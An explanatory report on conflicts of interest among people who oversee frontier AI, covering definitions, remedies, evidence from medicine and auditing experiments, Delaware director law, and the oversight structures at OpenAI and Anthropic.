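# Managing conflicts of interest among people who oversee frontier AI

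## What is a conflict of interest, and who oversees frontier AI?

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money or loyalty, risks swaying a person's professional judgement, whether or not it does. Doctors, auditors and civil servants have had conflict-of-interest rules for decades. The same problem now arises among the people who oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some own shares in the companies they judge. Others used to work there, would like to, or belong to organisations that need the companies' money or access to their models.

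### The definition and its parts

The usual starting point is a 1993 account by Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard. He described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, built on Thompson's work and defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*). Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, added that people must reasonably believe the risk is substantial; without some such threshold, almost any tie would count as a conflict.

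In a hypothetical case, Ruth works for a non-profit that tests AI models. She is judging whether a developer's new model would help an unskilled person carry out a cyberattack, and the developer's board will read her report before deciding whether to release the model. She also owns $40,000 of the developer's shares.

The primary interest is the purpose of the professional work. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for Ruth it is an accurate finding about the model. Her shares are a secondary interest. Hope of a job, a wish for recognition or loyalty to friends could also be secondary interests, but most rules concentrate on money. According to the Institute of Medicine committee, this is because money is easier to measure and regulate fairly, not because it is more corrupting. Owning shares is not wrong in itself, and Ruth's become objectionable only if they outweigh accuracy in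 her decisions.

The third part is the conflict itself, which is a set of circumstances, not an event. Ruth has a conflict from the day she takes the assignment, before she runs any tests, and she still has it even if her report is flawless.

Some hard choices fall outside the definition of a conflict of interest. Suppose Ruth has signed a confidentiality agreement and then finds a flaw that the public ought to know about. She has a legitimate duty both to keep her promise and to protect the public. The National Academies committee calls this clash between two primary interests a conflict of obligation, and selling her shares would not resolve it.

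### Why personal honesty does not settle the matter

Thompson argues that Ruth has a conflict of interest because of her circumstances, not her character, so she has one even if she would never shade a result for money. She may well never do so, but outsiders have no good way to check. A test report rests on many small choices, such as which prompts to try and when to stop, and nobody can tell her motive from them. Ruth may not know it herself. Archon Fung and Thompson write in the Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* that "officials may deceive themselves about their motives". Investigating her motives seriously would mean going through her finances and private messages for every report she wrote.

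Most people who rely on Ruth's report cannot judge it for themselves, and those who can may only manage it after the harm. This weakens her better argument, which is that people should judge the report and ignore her savings. The problem is acute in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An outsider therefore cannot simply rerun Ruth's tests. Conflict rules also serve to sustain public confidence, since a correct finding is of limited use if nobody believes it.

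Judging the situation will sometimes exclude an honest evaluator who would have done better work than her replacement. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how often ties like hers change conclusions, which researchers have studied most closely in medicine.

### Bias, corruption and regulatory capture

Bias is a distortion of judgement. Ruth can have a conflict of interest without being biased, and a colleague who owns no shares can still be biased by a strong belief that AI is harmless.

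The OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, says in its guidelines for public officials that a conflict of interest "is not ipso facto corruption". It uses the terms misconduct, abuse of office or corruption once a private interest has compromised an official's work. If Ruth deleted a bad result to protect the share price, her employer would need to investigate and punish her, whereas conflict rules are meant to apply before she does anything wrong.

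*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) defines regulatory capture as a regulatory agency advancing the interests of the industry it regulates, or of special interest groups, in place of the public's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process "need not be a corrupt one". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology moves fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows more than its regulator, and all three conditions apply to AI. Personal conflicts of interest are one route to capture, for instance when an agency hires heavily from industry. But an agency whose staff own no shares could still be captured if all its information comes from the companies.

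### Individual and institutional conflicts

Ruth's shares give her an individual conflict. An organisation can have an institutional conflict through its funding, its contracts or its dependence on access. If the developer supplies half the income of Ruth's employer, that puts pressure on every evaluator there, including those who own no shares. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) also counts the private holdings of senior officials, because these officials make decisions for the institution. Shares held by Ruth's boss, who assigns the work and signs off the reports, would be an example.

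Institutional conflicts are harder to deal with than individual ones. Someone higher up who gains nothing from an employee's conflict can usually review it, but when the organisation itself has the conflict, the reviewers are often people whose standing depends on its income. In a survey of American medical colleges that the Institute of Medicine cites, only 38 percent of the institutions that replied had a policy covering their own financial interests.

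Dependence on industry money can also be expensive to end. The American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42 percent of its 2006–2007 budget to come from the pharmaceutical industry. It calculated that refusing all industry money without cutting services would add about $600 to each member's annual dues, bringing them to about $1,000.

### Actual, apparent and potential conflicts

Authorities disagree about whether to separate "actual" conflicts from "perceived" ones. The OECD does, as does *Conflict of interest in organizations* (2025), guidance from the international standards body ISO. Both recognise actual, apparent and potential conflicts. Thompson and the Institute of Medicine committee object to the distinction. They argue that every conflict is partly a matter of appearances because outsiders cannot see motives, and that calling one "merely perceived" suggests no real conflict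 exists until somebody gives in to it. They also argue that a loose standard of appearances lets people treat uninformed suspicion as a charge.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Under the OECD wording, an actual conflict requires only an interest that *could* improperly influence the official, so Ruth has one. An apparent conflict is one where the worry turns out to be mistaken, for example if a newspaper reports that Ruth owns the shares when she sold them a year ago. Publishing the facts should be enough to deal with it. A potential conflict is one that would arise if her duties changed, for example if she owns the shares but has not yet had to test that company's models. The categories do harm mainly when people call an actual conflict "perceived" to play it down.

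### Who oversees frontier AI

Directors and trustees work within a company's own structure. A board can delay a release or replace the chief executive, and at some companies trustees choose some of the directors.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices. They decide what to conclude and, where their contracts allow it, what to publish, but generally cannot stop a release. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that this work typically happens when a developer opts in or pays for it, and that the developer controls the terms either way. Legislators have started to change this. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California followed in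 September with a scheme for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check AI systems against set criteria, but it does not require companies to use one.

Advisory panels recommend policies or technical standards to governments and companies. They cannot issue orders, but their wording can end up in rules that bind a whole industry.

Government AI safety staff run the government's own AI tests. In the United States they work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. They may also come to decide who else can test, because a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would make CAISI the main licensing body for independent verification organisations (IVOs) that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk.

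### How serious is a conflict?

Thompson and the Institute of Medicine committee judge the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely the secondary interest is to have undue influence and how much harm that influence would cause.

The likelihood of influence depends first on the value of the interest, which the committee measures against typical income in the profession. If evaluators like Ruth earn $120,000, her shares are worth four months' pay. It also depends on how long and close the relationship is, so a continuing seat on a company's advisory board matters more than a single speaking fee. Finally, it depends on how much discretion the person has. A laboratory technician with a conflict worries the committee less than the lead investigator of a drug trial, and a standard method leaves less room for influence than an improvised one. Kalkar and colleagues note that methods for evaluating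 AI are still maturing, so Ruth has a lot of discretion.

The harm from a conflict of interest depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone independent reviews it. The committee gives the medical example of a practice guideline, which can shape the care of millions of patients. A finding about a widely used model may affect as many people. Independent review is often limited. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically give assessors non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

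So an AI evaluator's conflict of interest can be severe even when the sum is modest. The same $40,000 would matter much less if the engineer who sets up Ruth's computers held it. It could matter more if a director with a deciding vote on release held it, though the sum might be trivial to a wealthy director. A holder on a twenty-member advisory panel would have less influence over the outcome, but the outcome might cover every developer at once.

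### The remedies

The table runs roughly from the mildest remedy to the strictest.

| Remedy | How it should work | What it would require in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People who rely on the judgement learn about the interest and can allow for it | Ruth states in her report that she owns $40,000 of the developer's shares |
| Recusal | The person withdraws from one decision and keeps the post | She hands this test to a colleague and stays out of all discussion of it |
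| Waiver with conditions | An authority lets the person take part because it needs their skills, and adds safeguards | She gets written permission, and a second evaluator checks her scoring |
| Divestment | Giving up the interest removes its pull | She sells the shares before she starts |
| Cooling-off period | Time weakens old loyalties and delays the reward of a new job | She waits, say, two years between working for the developer and testing its models, in either direction |
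| Outright bar | Nobody with such a tie may hold the post | She chooses between her job and owning shares in any developer |
| Taking payment out of the company's hands | The judge no longer owes its income to the company it judges | Her employer draws its fee from an independent fund, and somebody other than the developer selects it |

Other lists are shorter. US federal ethics policy follows three Ds, "disclosure, disqualification and divestiture", according to the National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*. Thompson groups the options as disclosure, management and prohibition, and would apply stricter procedures to more severe conflicts.

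Disclosure comes first in all of these because nobody can manage or forbid an interest they do not know about. But disclosure is seldom enough. The OECD guidelines state that registering an interest does not in itself resolve a conflict, and readers of Ruth's report may have no other evaluator to turn to.

The waiver fits awkwardly on the scale because it lets Ruth do more than recusal would. The argument for it is that sometimes only the conflicted person can do the work properly. A medical equivalent is the scientist who holds the patent on a treatment and helps design its first trial. Thompson warns that managing a conflict turns into simply permitting it unless someone independent monitors it.

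Cooling-off periods cover jobs, so they would not affect Ruth's shares. Someone also has to track who moves where, and the OECD's *Conflict of interest* page reports that most member countries do not know whether they are adequately containing the risks of such moves.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules are not always better. The OECD cautions that heavy restrictions may deter people from public office, and a ban on all past or present ties would do the most harm in a field with few qualified evaluators.

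Only the last remedy in the table directly addresses the institutional conflict. Even if Ruth sold all her shares, her employer would still need the developer's fees. This is why Brundage and colleagues want other payment arrangements explored urgently. Under a different arrangement, the developer would still hold the AI model, so Ruth's employer would need the developer's goodwill to run the next test unless a law or contract guaranteed access.

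## Do conflicts of interest change what experts conclude?

In medicine, experts with a financial tie to a company reach conclusions that favour it somewhat more often than experts without one. In experiments, merely putting people on one side of a dispute shifts their judgement, even when they can earn money by being accurate. These effects are usually moderate, and nobody seems to have measured them properly in AI.

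### Company money and drug trials

The main evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The 2017 update by Lundh and colleagues covers 75 papers, each comparing drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Together the papers included more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

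| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the treatment's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

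A risk ratio of 1 means no difference. If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The figure for harms is too imprecise to support any conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

The reviewers found that company-sponsored studies did as well as others on randomising patients, following them up and reporting the outcomes they had planned to report, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers infer a bias that the standard quality checklists miss. For example, a company can run a trial impeccably but test its drug against a weak rival.

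Industry-funded trials may also have more positive results for an innocent reason, which is that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in. Smaller studies do not settle the matter. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85 percent of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67 percent of the rest. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers separated trials that compared the therapy with another active drug from trials that compared it with a placebo or nothing. That could mean that the choice of comparison explains some of the gap, or only that the 37 trials without industry funding were too few to split into groups. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no link between industry involvement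 and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials, but only 12 percent of those trials lacked industry money. By contrast, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

Conflicts of interest may influence experts' conclusions more easily than their measurements. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in animal studies without industry sponsorship. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached conclusions favouring the drugs, compared with 21 of 28 others. The numbers are small and chance could explain the difference in conclusions, but it is in the same direction as the difference in the last row of the table.

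People who oversee AI mostly interpret evidence and make recommendations, so a second Cochrane review fits their work more closely. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) covers 21 studies of documents in which medical experts give advice. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were more likely to recommend the drug or device in question, with a combined risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For advisory committee reports alone, the ratio was 1.20, with an interval that just included no difference. The reviewers combined the document types although they had originally planned to analyse them separately. Fifteen of the 21 studies also compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as the drugs they covered. The association between conflicts and favourable recommendations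 is therefore fairly consistent in direction but uncertain in size.

### Meals and prescriptions

Much smaller interests are also associated with different decisions. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) matched records of company payments with the prescribing of 279,669 American doctors. Ninety-five percent of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting one of the four drugs studied were more likely to prescribe that drug over its competitors. The odds were 18 percent higher for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and more than double for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, tended to prescribe the promoted drug more often.

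DeJong and colleagues rightly call this "an association, not a cause-and-effect relationship". Sales representatives have every reason to buy lunch for their best customers and to visit the very best ones most often, so the same pattern could appear even if no meal changed a prescription. The data also include many prescriptions that doctors wrote before the meals, because the payments ran from August to December 2013 but the prescriptions covered the whole year.

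Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, avoided much of this problem by comparing each doctor with the same doctor a little earlier. They followed more than 20,000 doctors who gave cancer drugs to patients on Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Nearly all the payments were again for meals. Spending on a drug jumped in the month its maker paid the doctor, was 4 percent higher over the following year, and then returned to normal.

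A doctor's long-standing preference for a drug cannot explain a jump in one particular month, so this is much better evidence of cause. It is still not conclusive, because a doctor who has just become interested in a drug may be more willing to see its representative. The meal also comes with a sales talk, so the study cannot separate the effect of gratitude from the effect of persuasion.

Carey and colleagues found no improvement in survival among patients whose doctors received these visits, and could rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than 0.74 percentage points. Defenders of the visits say that doctors learn something useful from them, which ought to help their patients live longer. Carey and colleagues tracked patients for only one or two years, and they allow that some benefit might appear later.

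Doctors may not notice when a drug company's hospitality changes what they prescribe. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a systematic review, describes a study in which prescribing of two drugs tripled after their maker flew doctors to an all-expenses-paid symposium. The doctors insisted that the trip had not affected them. The review also includes null results, such as a finding that doctors who attended lunches paid for by a drug company were not significantly more likely to ask their hospital to stock that company's drug.

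### Experiments that put people on a side

Because doctors choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, researchers using records of real doctors can never fully separate its effect from the traits of those who accept it. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the conflict at random.

In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a motorcycle accident. One person played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other the defendant. Each then guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded the plaintiff. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants', even though participants earned a reward for a close guess.

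Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce the bias. Among 98 business students, the guesses of pairs in the ordinary version of the game differed by about $21,800, and 35 percent of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour even though delay cost both sides money. Among pairs asked to begin by listing the weaknesses in their own case, guesses differed by only about $4,700, and 4 percent failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune.

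Auditors, unlike litigants, are supposed to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 working auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. None of them earned anything by approving the accounts, and all had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", which should have alerted them to the risk of bias.

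Another of their experiments tested whether people can set a role aside. Volunteers acted as buyers, sellers and advisers in the sale of a company that independent experts valued at $14 million. At the end, each adviser estimated the company's value in private, with a cash bonus for coming close to the experts' figure. Sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

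Some of these advisers received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some were hoping for future business. Their private bias did not differ significantly between the three groups. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to one side mattered more than money. That conclusion seems too strong for an experiment with 56 advisers, six combinations of role and pay, and a few dollars at stake. The experiment does show that a flat fee is not enough to make an adviser neutral.

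### How an honest person becomes biased

The process starts with evidence that a fair-minded person could read in more than one way. Suppose Ruth, the evaluator with $40,000 of the developer's shares, gives the model 20 attempts to break into a practice network. It succeeds twice, both times after she gave it a hint. She could count the successes, because a real attacker might already know what the hint contained, or discard them, because the model did not find the way in by itself.

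Her interest then affects how she weighs the reasons. If she would welcome a reassuring result, she thinks first of the arguments for discarding the two successes, finds them good enough, and stops there. She would have gone back to check the logs before accepting an alarming reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias in their experiments to this kind of selective evaluation of information. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are largely unaware of doing this.

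When Ruth looks back, she remembers considering real reasons, so she sincerely concludes that she was fair. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their version of this account "moral seduction theory" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and use it to explain why professionals often do not know how far a conflict has compromised them.

If this account is right, a training course about bias would help Ruth little. Making her write out the case against her own conclusion might help more, as it did for the business students. But nobody has shown that the effect lasts in someone who does the same job for the same client every month.

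AI evaluation leaves plenty of room for this process. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes several ways a test score depends on people's choices. Test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, and filters that search for matching text cannot exclude paraphrased versions. Scores can also vary with how many attempts the model gets and how much computation it may use. Evaluators often have one AI model grade another's answers, but agreement fell towards 70 percent for models of similar quality, and some AI graders favoured longer answers or whichever answer came first.

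An AI safety finding depends on a judgement about what the test score means. Someone has to decide how much help to an unskilled attacker is too much, and there may be no actual attack to learn from. A drug trial that counts deaths leaves much less room for interpretation. If ambiguity is what allows conflicts of interest to influence conclusions, AI evaluators should be at least as susceptible to that influence as the people who run drug trials, but this prediction still needs testing.

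### The case that medicine worries too much

In 2015 Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist, published three essays in the *New England Journal of Medicine* arguing that suspicion of industry ties had gone too far. *Reconnecting the Dots* (Rosenbaum, 2015) accepts that some ties may compromise science but says that others have brought many benefits, and calls for rational assessment instead of outrage. Thomas Stossel, a Harvard physician, argued the case more combatively the same year in his book *Pharmaphobia*, which blames conflict-of-interest rules for holding back medical innovation.

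Sceptics argue that a tie does not prove bias. Rosenbaum (2015), in *Understanding Bias*, adds that money is blamed partly because it is the easiest motive to study. Researchers cannot randomly assign some doctors to want tenure and others to be driven by ideology. The sceptics' first point is a fair criticism of the meal study and of many of the trials in the Cochrane reviews, but a weak one against Moore and colleagues, who assigned the tie at random, and Carey and colleagues, who compared doctors with themselves. Other motives surely bias people too. But ambition and ideology bias different scientists in different directions, whereas a manufacturer's money nearly always favours its own product, so the errors it causes don't cancel out.

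The sceptics also say that suspicion is itself a bias, and an experiment supports them. According to The New Republic, Aaron Kesselheim gave doctors descriptions of trials of fictitious drugs, varying only the stated funding. The doctors rated the research as less rigorous when they thought industry had paid for it. They seem to have been wrong to do so, since Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials were about as well run as others. It would have been more reasonable to doubt whether the sponsor had asked a fair question or summarised the answer fairly.

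Their most serious argument concerns expertise. Rosenbaum fears that strict rules replace true experts with "people whose key asset is being conflict-free". Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell (2015), in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, call her claims of harm "data-free". All three are former senior editors of the journal that published her. They report that when two of them ran it, finding outstanding authors without conflicts for editorials and reviews was "sometimes difficult, but nearly always possible". They are relying on memory rather than a count, and medicine has far more specialists than AI evaluation does. Neither side measures how much expertise the rules exclude.

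Steinbrook and colleagues also rely on Thompson's argument that outsiders cannot see motives. That argument justifies having rules, but how strict they should be still depends on how large the bias is.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Steinbrook and colleagues agree that collaboration with industry can speed up medical progress, and would keep research funding and genuine consulting on research projects. They object to speaking fees, gifts and vague consulting arrangements, and they think a doctor who develops a product should not evaluate it. Someone could accept everything Rosenbaum says about the value of working with companies and still agree with that last point. Similarly, a researcher who helped a developer build a model's safeguards may be well suited to explain them to Ruth, but someone else should probably decide whether they work.

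### What researchers have measured in AI

There is very little direct evidence from AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examines such conflicts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, but its evidence that they distort findings comes from research on drugs and nutrition. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, finds that industry-funded papers attract more citations and increasingly cite one another. This suggests that company money influences which topics get attention, but it doesn't show whether the funded papers report more favorable results.

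Developers' own test scores could be compared with scores that outsiders obtain for the same models, but there is little data for this. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, so a reader cannot tell whether a gap in scores reflects the models or how they were tested. Testing is more restricted for models that stay on the developer's servers, because outsiders need permission.

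*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) asserts that outside re-tests have exposed selective disclosure and secretly altered models, but makes no such comparison itself. In its experiment, seven AI models graded other models' answers, and some gave higher scores when they knew which model had written an answer. This finding supports hiding model names from AI graders, but it is not evidence about human evaluators who have a stake in the result.

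Even a good comparison of developers' scores with outside evaluators' scores would have trouble separating bias from skill. Developers know their models best and may get higher scores by running them more skilfully, but on a test of dangerous abilities, a higher score is the result they don't want. Repeating the auditor experiment with AI evaluators would avoid this problem. Researchers could give professional evaluators the same ambiguous test records, randomly tell half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had, and count how often each group called the model safe.

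## What conflicts do directors and trustees of AI companies face?

Many directors of frontier developers own shares in the company they oversee. US law has detailed rules on directors' conflicts of interest, but they are mainly meant to protect shareholders from self-dealing. A director can profit from a rushed model release without breaking these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body that is supposed to be independent of the profit motive. OpenAI's can stop a release, but it belongs to a foundation that owns a very large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, but their main power is to choose directors.

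### What a director owes the company

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware corporations. Delaware directors must inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care) and put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). If they meet both duties, courts rarely second-guess their decisions, even those that turn out badly.

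Suppose Martin sits on the board that will read Ruth's report on whether the new model helps with cyberattacks. He owns $5 million of the developer's shares, and releasing the model now instead of in six months would probably raise the share price by 4 percent, which is worth $200,000 to him. In an ordinary company nobody would object, because shareholders usually want directors to own shares so that directors gain when shareholders do.

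Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, so their directors' duties are somewhat different. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that such a company's board can pursue stockholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's board could have taken that worry into account.

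Martin's board may therefore hold the model back for safety reasons, at some cost to shareholders, but the law does little to make it do so. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. People the model might harm cannot sue on this ground. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law also provides that owning shares does not, on its own, give a director a conflict in this balancing, so Martin can count as disinterested when he weighs public safety against the price of his own shares.

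### How a board clears a conflicted transaction

Delaware law is much stricter when a director does business with the company. Klehr, a law firm, describes a transaction as interested when the director is on both sides of it, or would benefit from it in a way that the corporation or its stockholders generally do not share. If Martin also owned a data-centre firm that wanted to lease computers to the developer, Martin would be on both sides of the lease.

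Section 144 of the corporation law, which Delaware amended in March 2025, gives him three ways to protect the lease from a lawsuit:

- He discloses the facts, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the lease. According to Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21*, they must act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors has to approve it.
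- Stockholders with no interest in the lease approve it by a majority of the votes they cast.
- He shows that the lease is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

Under the definition Mondaq reproduces, a disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. For listed companies, Delaware's 2025 amendment also has courts presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence standards. The person suing needs strong and specific facts to overcome that presumption. The protection can also cover deals made before the amendment, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

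None of this would normally apply to the release of the model. The legal question is whether Martin is cheating the other stockholders, and he isn't, because he is not selling the company anything and they share his gain in proportion. He would have a conflict in Delaware's sense if, for example, he stood to receive a personal bonus on the launch date. In the broader sense he already has one, as Ruth does.

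### What stock exchanges mean by "independent"

Companies often describe their directors as independent, a word that has a technical meaning for listed companies. Most companies listed on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange must have a majority of independent directors on their boards. A director with any of the ties below, within the limits shown, does not count as independent.

| Tie | Nasdaq | New York Stock Exchange |
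|---|---|---|
| Job at the company | Now or in the past three years | Now or in the past three years |
| Pay from the company, apart from board fees | Over $120,000 in any twelve months of the past three years | Over $120,000 in any twelve months of the past three years |
| Business between the company and the director's own firm | Over $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more, in this or any of the past three financial years | Over $1 million or 2% of the other firm's revenue, whichever is more, in any of the past three financial years |
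| Shares in the company | No limit | No limit |

Similar limits cover close relatives and people who worked on the company's audit. Even when a director meets the numerical limits, the board must also decide that no other relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment.

Martin would fail these tests if the developer had paid him $130,000 for consulting two years ago, but his $5 million of shares do not count against him. Both exchanges say that owning shares does not necessarily stop a director from being independent, because their concern is whether directors can stand up to management. That is a reasonable aim, since executives sometimes overpay themselves. But a director who is independent of the chief executive can still have a financial reason to want the model released by Christmas.

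The business limits are also very loose for a company the size of a frontier developer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion. At that pace, 5 percent of a year's revenue is about $3.4 billion, so an executive whose firm bought $3 billion of Anthropic's services a year could pass Nasdaq's numerical test.

### OpenAI: a committee that can stop a release

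OpenAI started as a non-profit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the Foundation holds 26 percent of the shares. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion at the time. It also gave the Foundation a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

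The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, because they supervise charitable assets and OpenAI's belonged to a charity. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made a series of commitments, several of which bear directly on conflicts of interest:

- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and the company puts public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.
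- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, would stay off the company's board, as WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* sets out.
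- OpenAI gives the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it restricts the Foundation's powers, and leaders of the Foundation and the company report to them on progress towards the mission.

On paper, these commitments go well beyond corporate law. They put safety first rather than weighing it against other interests, and public officials with no stake in the outcome can sue to enforce them. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the commitments are stronger than earlier proposals, under which the Foundation would mostly have handed out grants.

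Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Kolter's committee normally gets involved only after that decision, so to block a release it has to overrule management, presumably with a launch depending on its answer.

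The two boards also overlap. When OpenAI restructured, it said that every member of the non-profit's board would serve on the company's, some as observers, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Bret Taylor chairs both. A director on both boards might approve a sales plan for the company and then judge, for the Foundation, whether the model that the plan depends on is safe to sell. Aprill says of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

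Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also advises the US government's AI testing centre, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He and Kolter fulfil OpenAI's promise of two Foundation directors who stay off the company's board, if an observer counts as being off it. An observer still hears the board discuss the company's revenue and rivals.

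### Outside interests at OpenAI

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that he had holdings worth at least $2.8 billion in other companies, some of which did business with OpenAI or hoped to. Taylor replied that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his investments.

OpenAI's deal to license content from Reddit in May 2024 shows how the ordinary rules apply to such a tie. Altman was a large Reddit shareholder. The companies disclosed this and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. This process is close to the first route in section 144. In April 2025 Altman also stepped down as chairman of Oklo, a nuclear power company, to avoid a conflict as it explored selling electricity to OpenAI.

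Those steps deal with individual contracts, but they do less about a chief executive whose outside wealth may rise with OpenAI's general growth. A company that sells power to data centres gains if OpenAI trains bigger models sooner, even if it never signs a contract with OpenAI. Altman cannot recuse himself from decisions about how fast OpenAI should grow.

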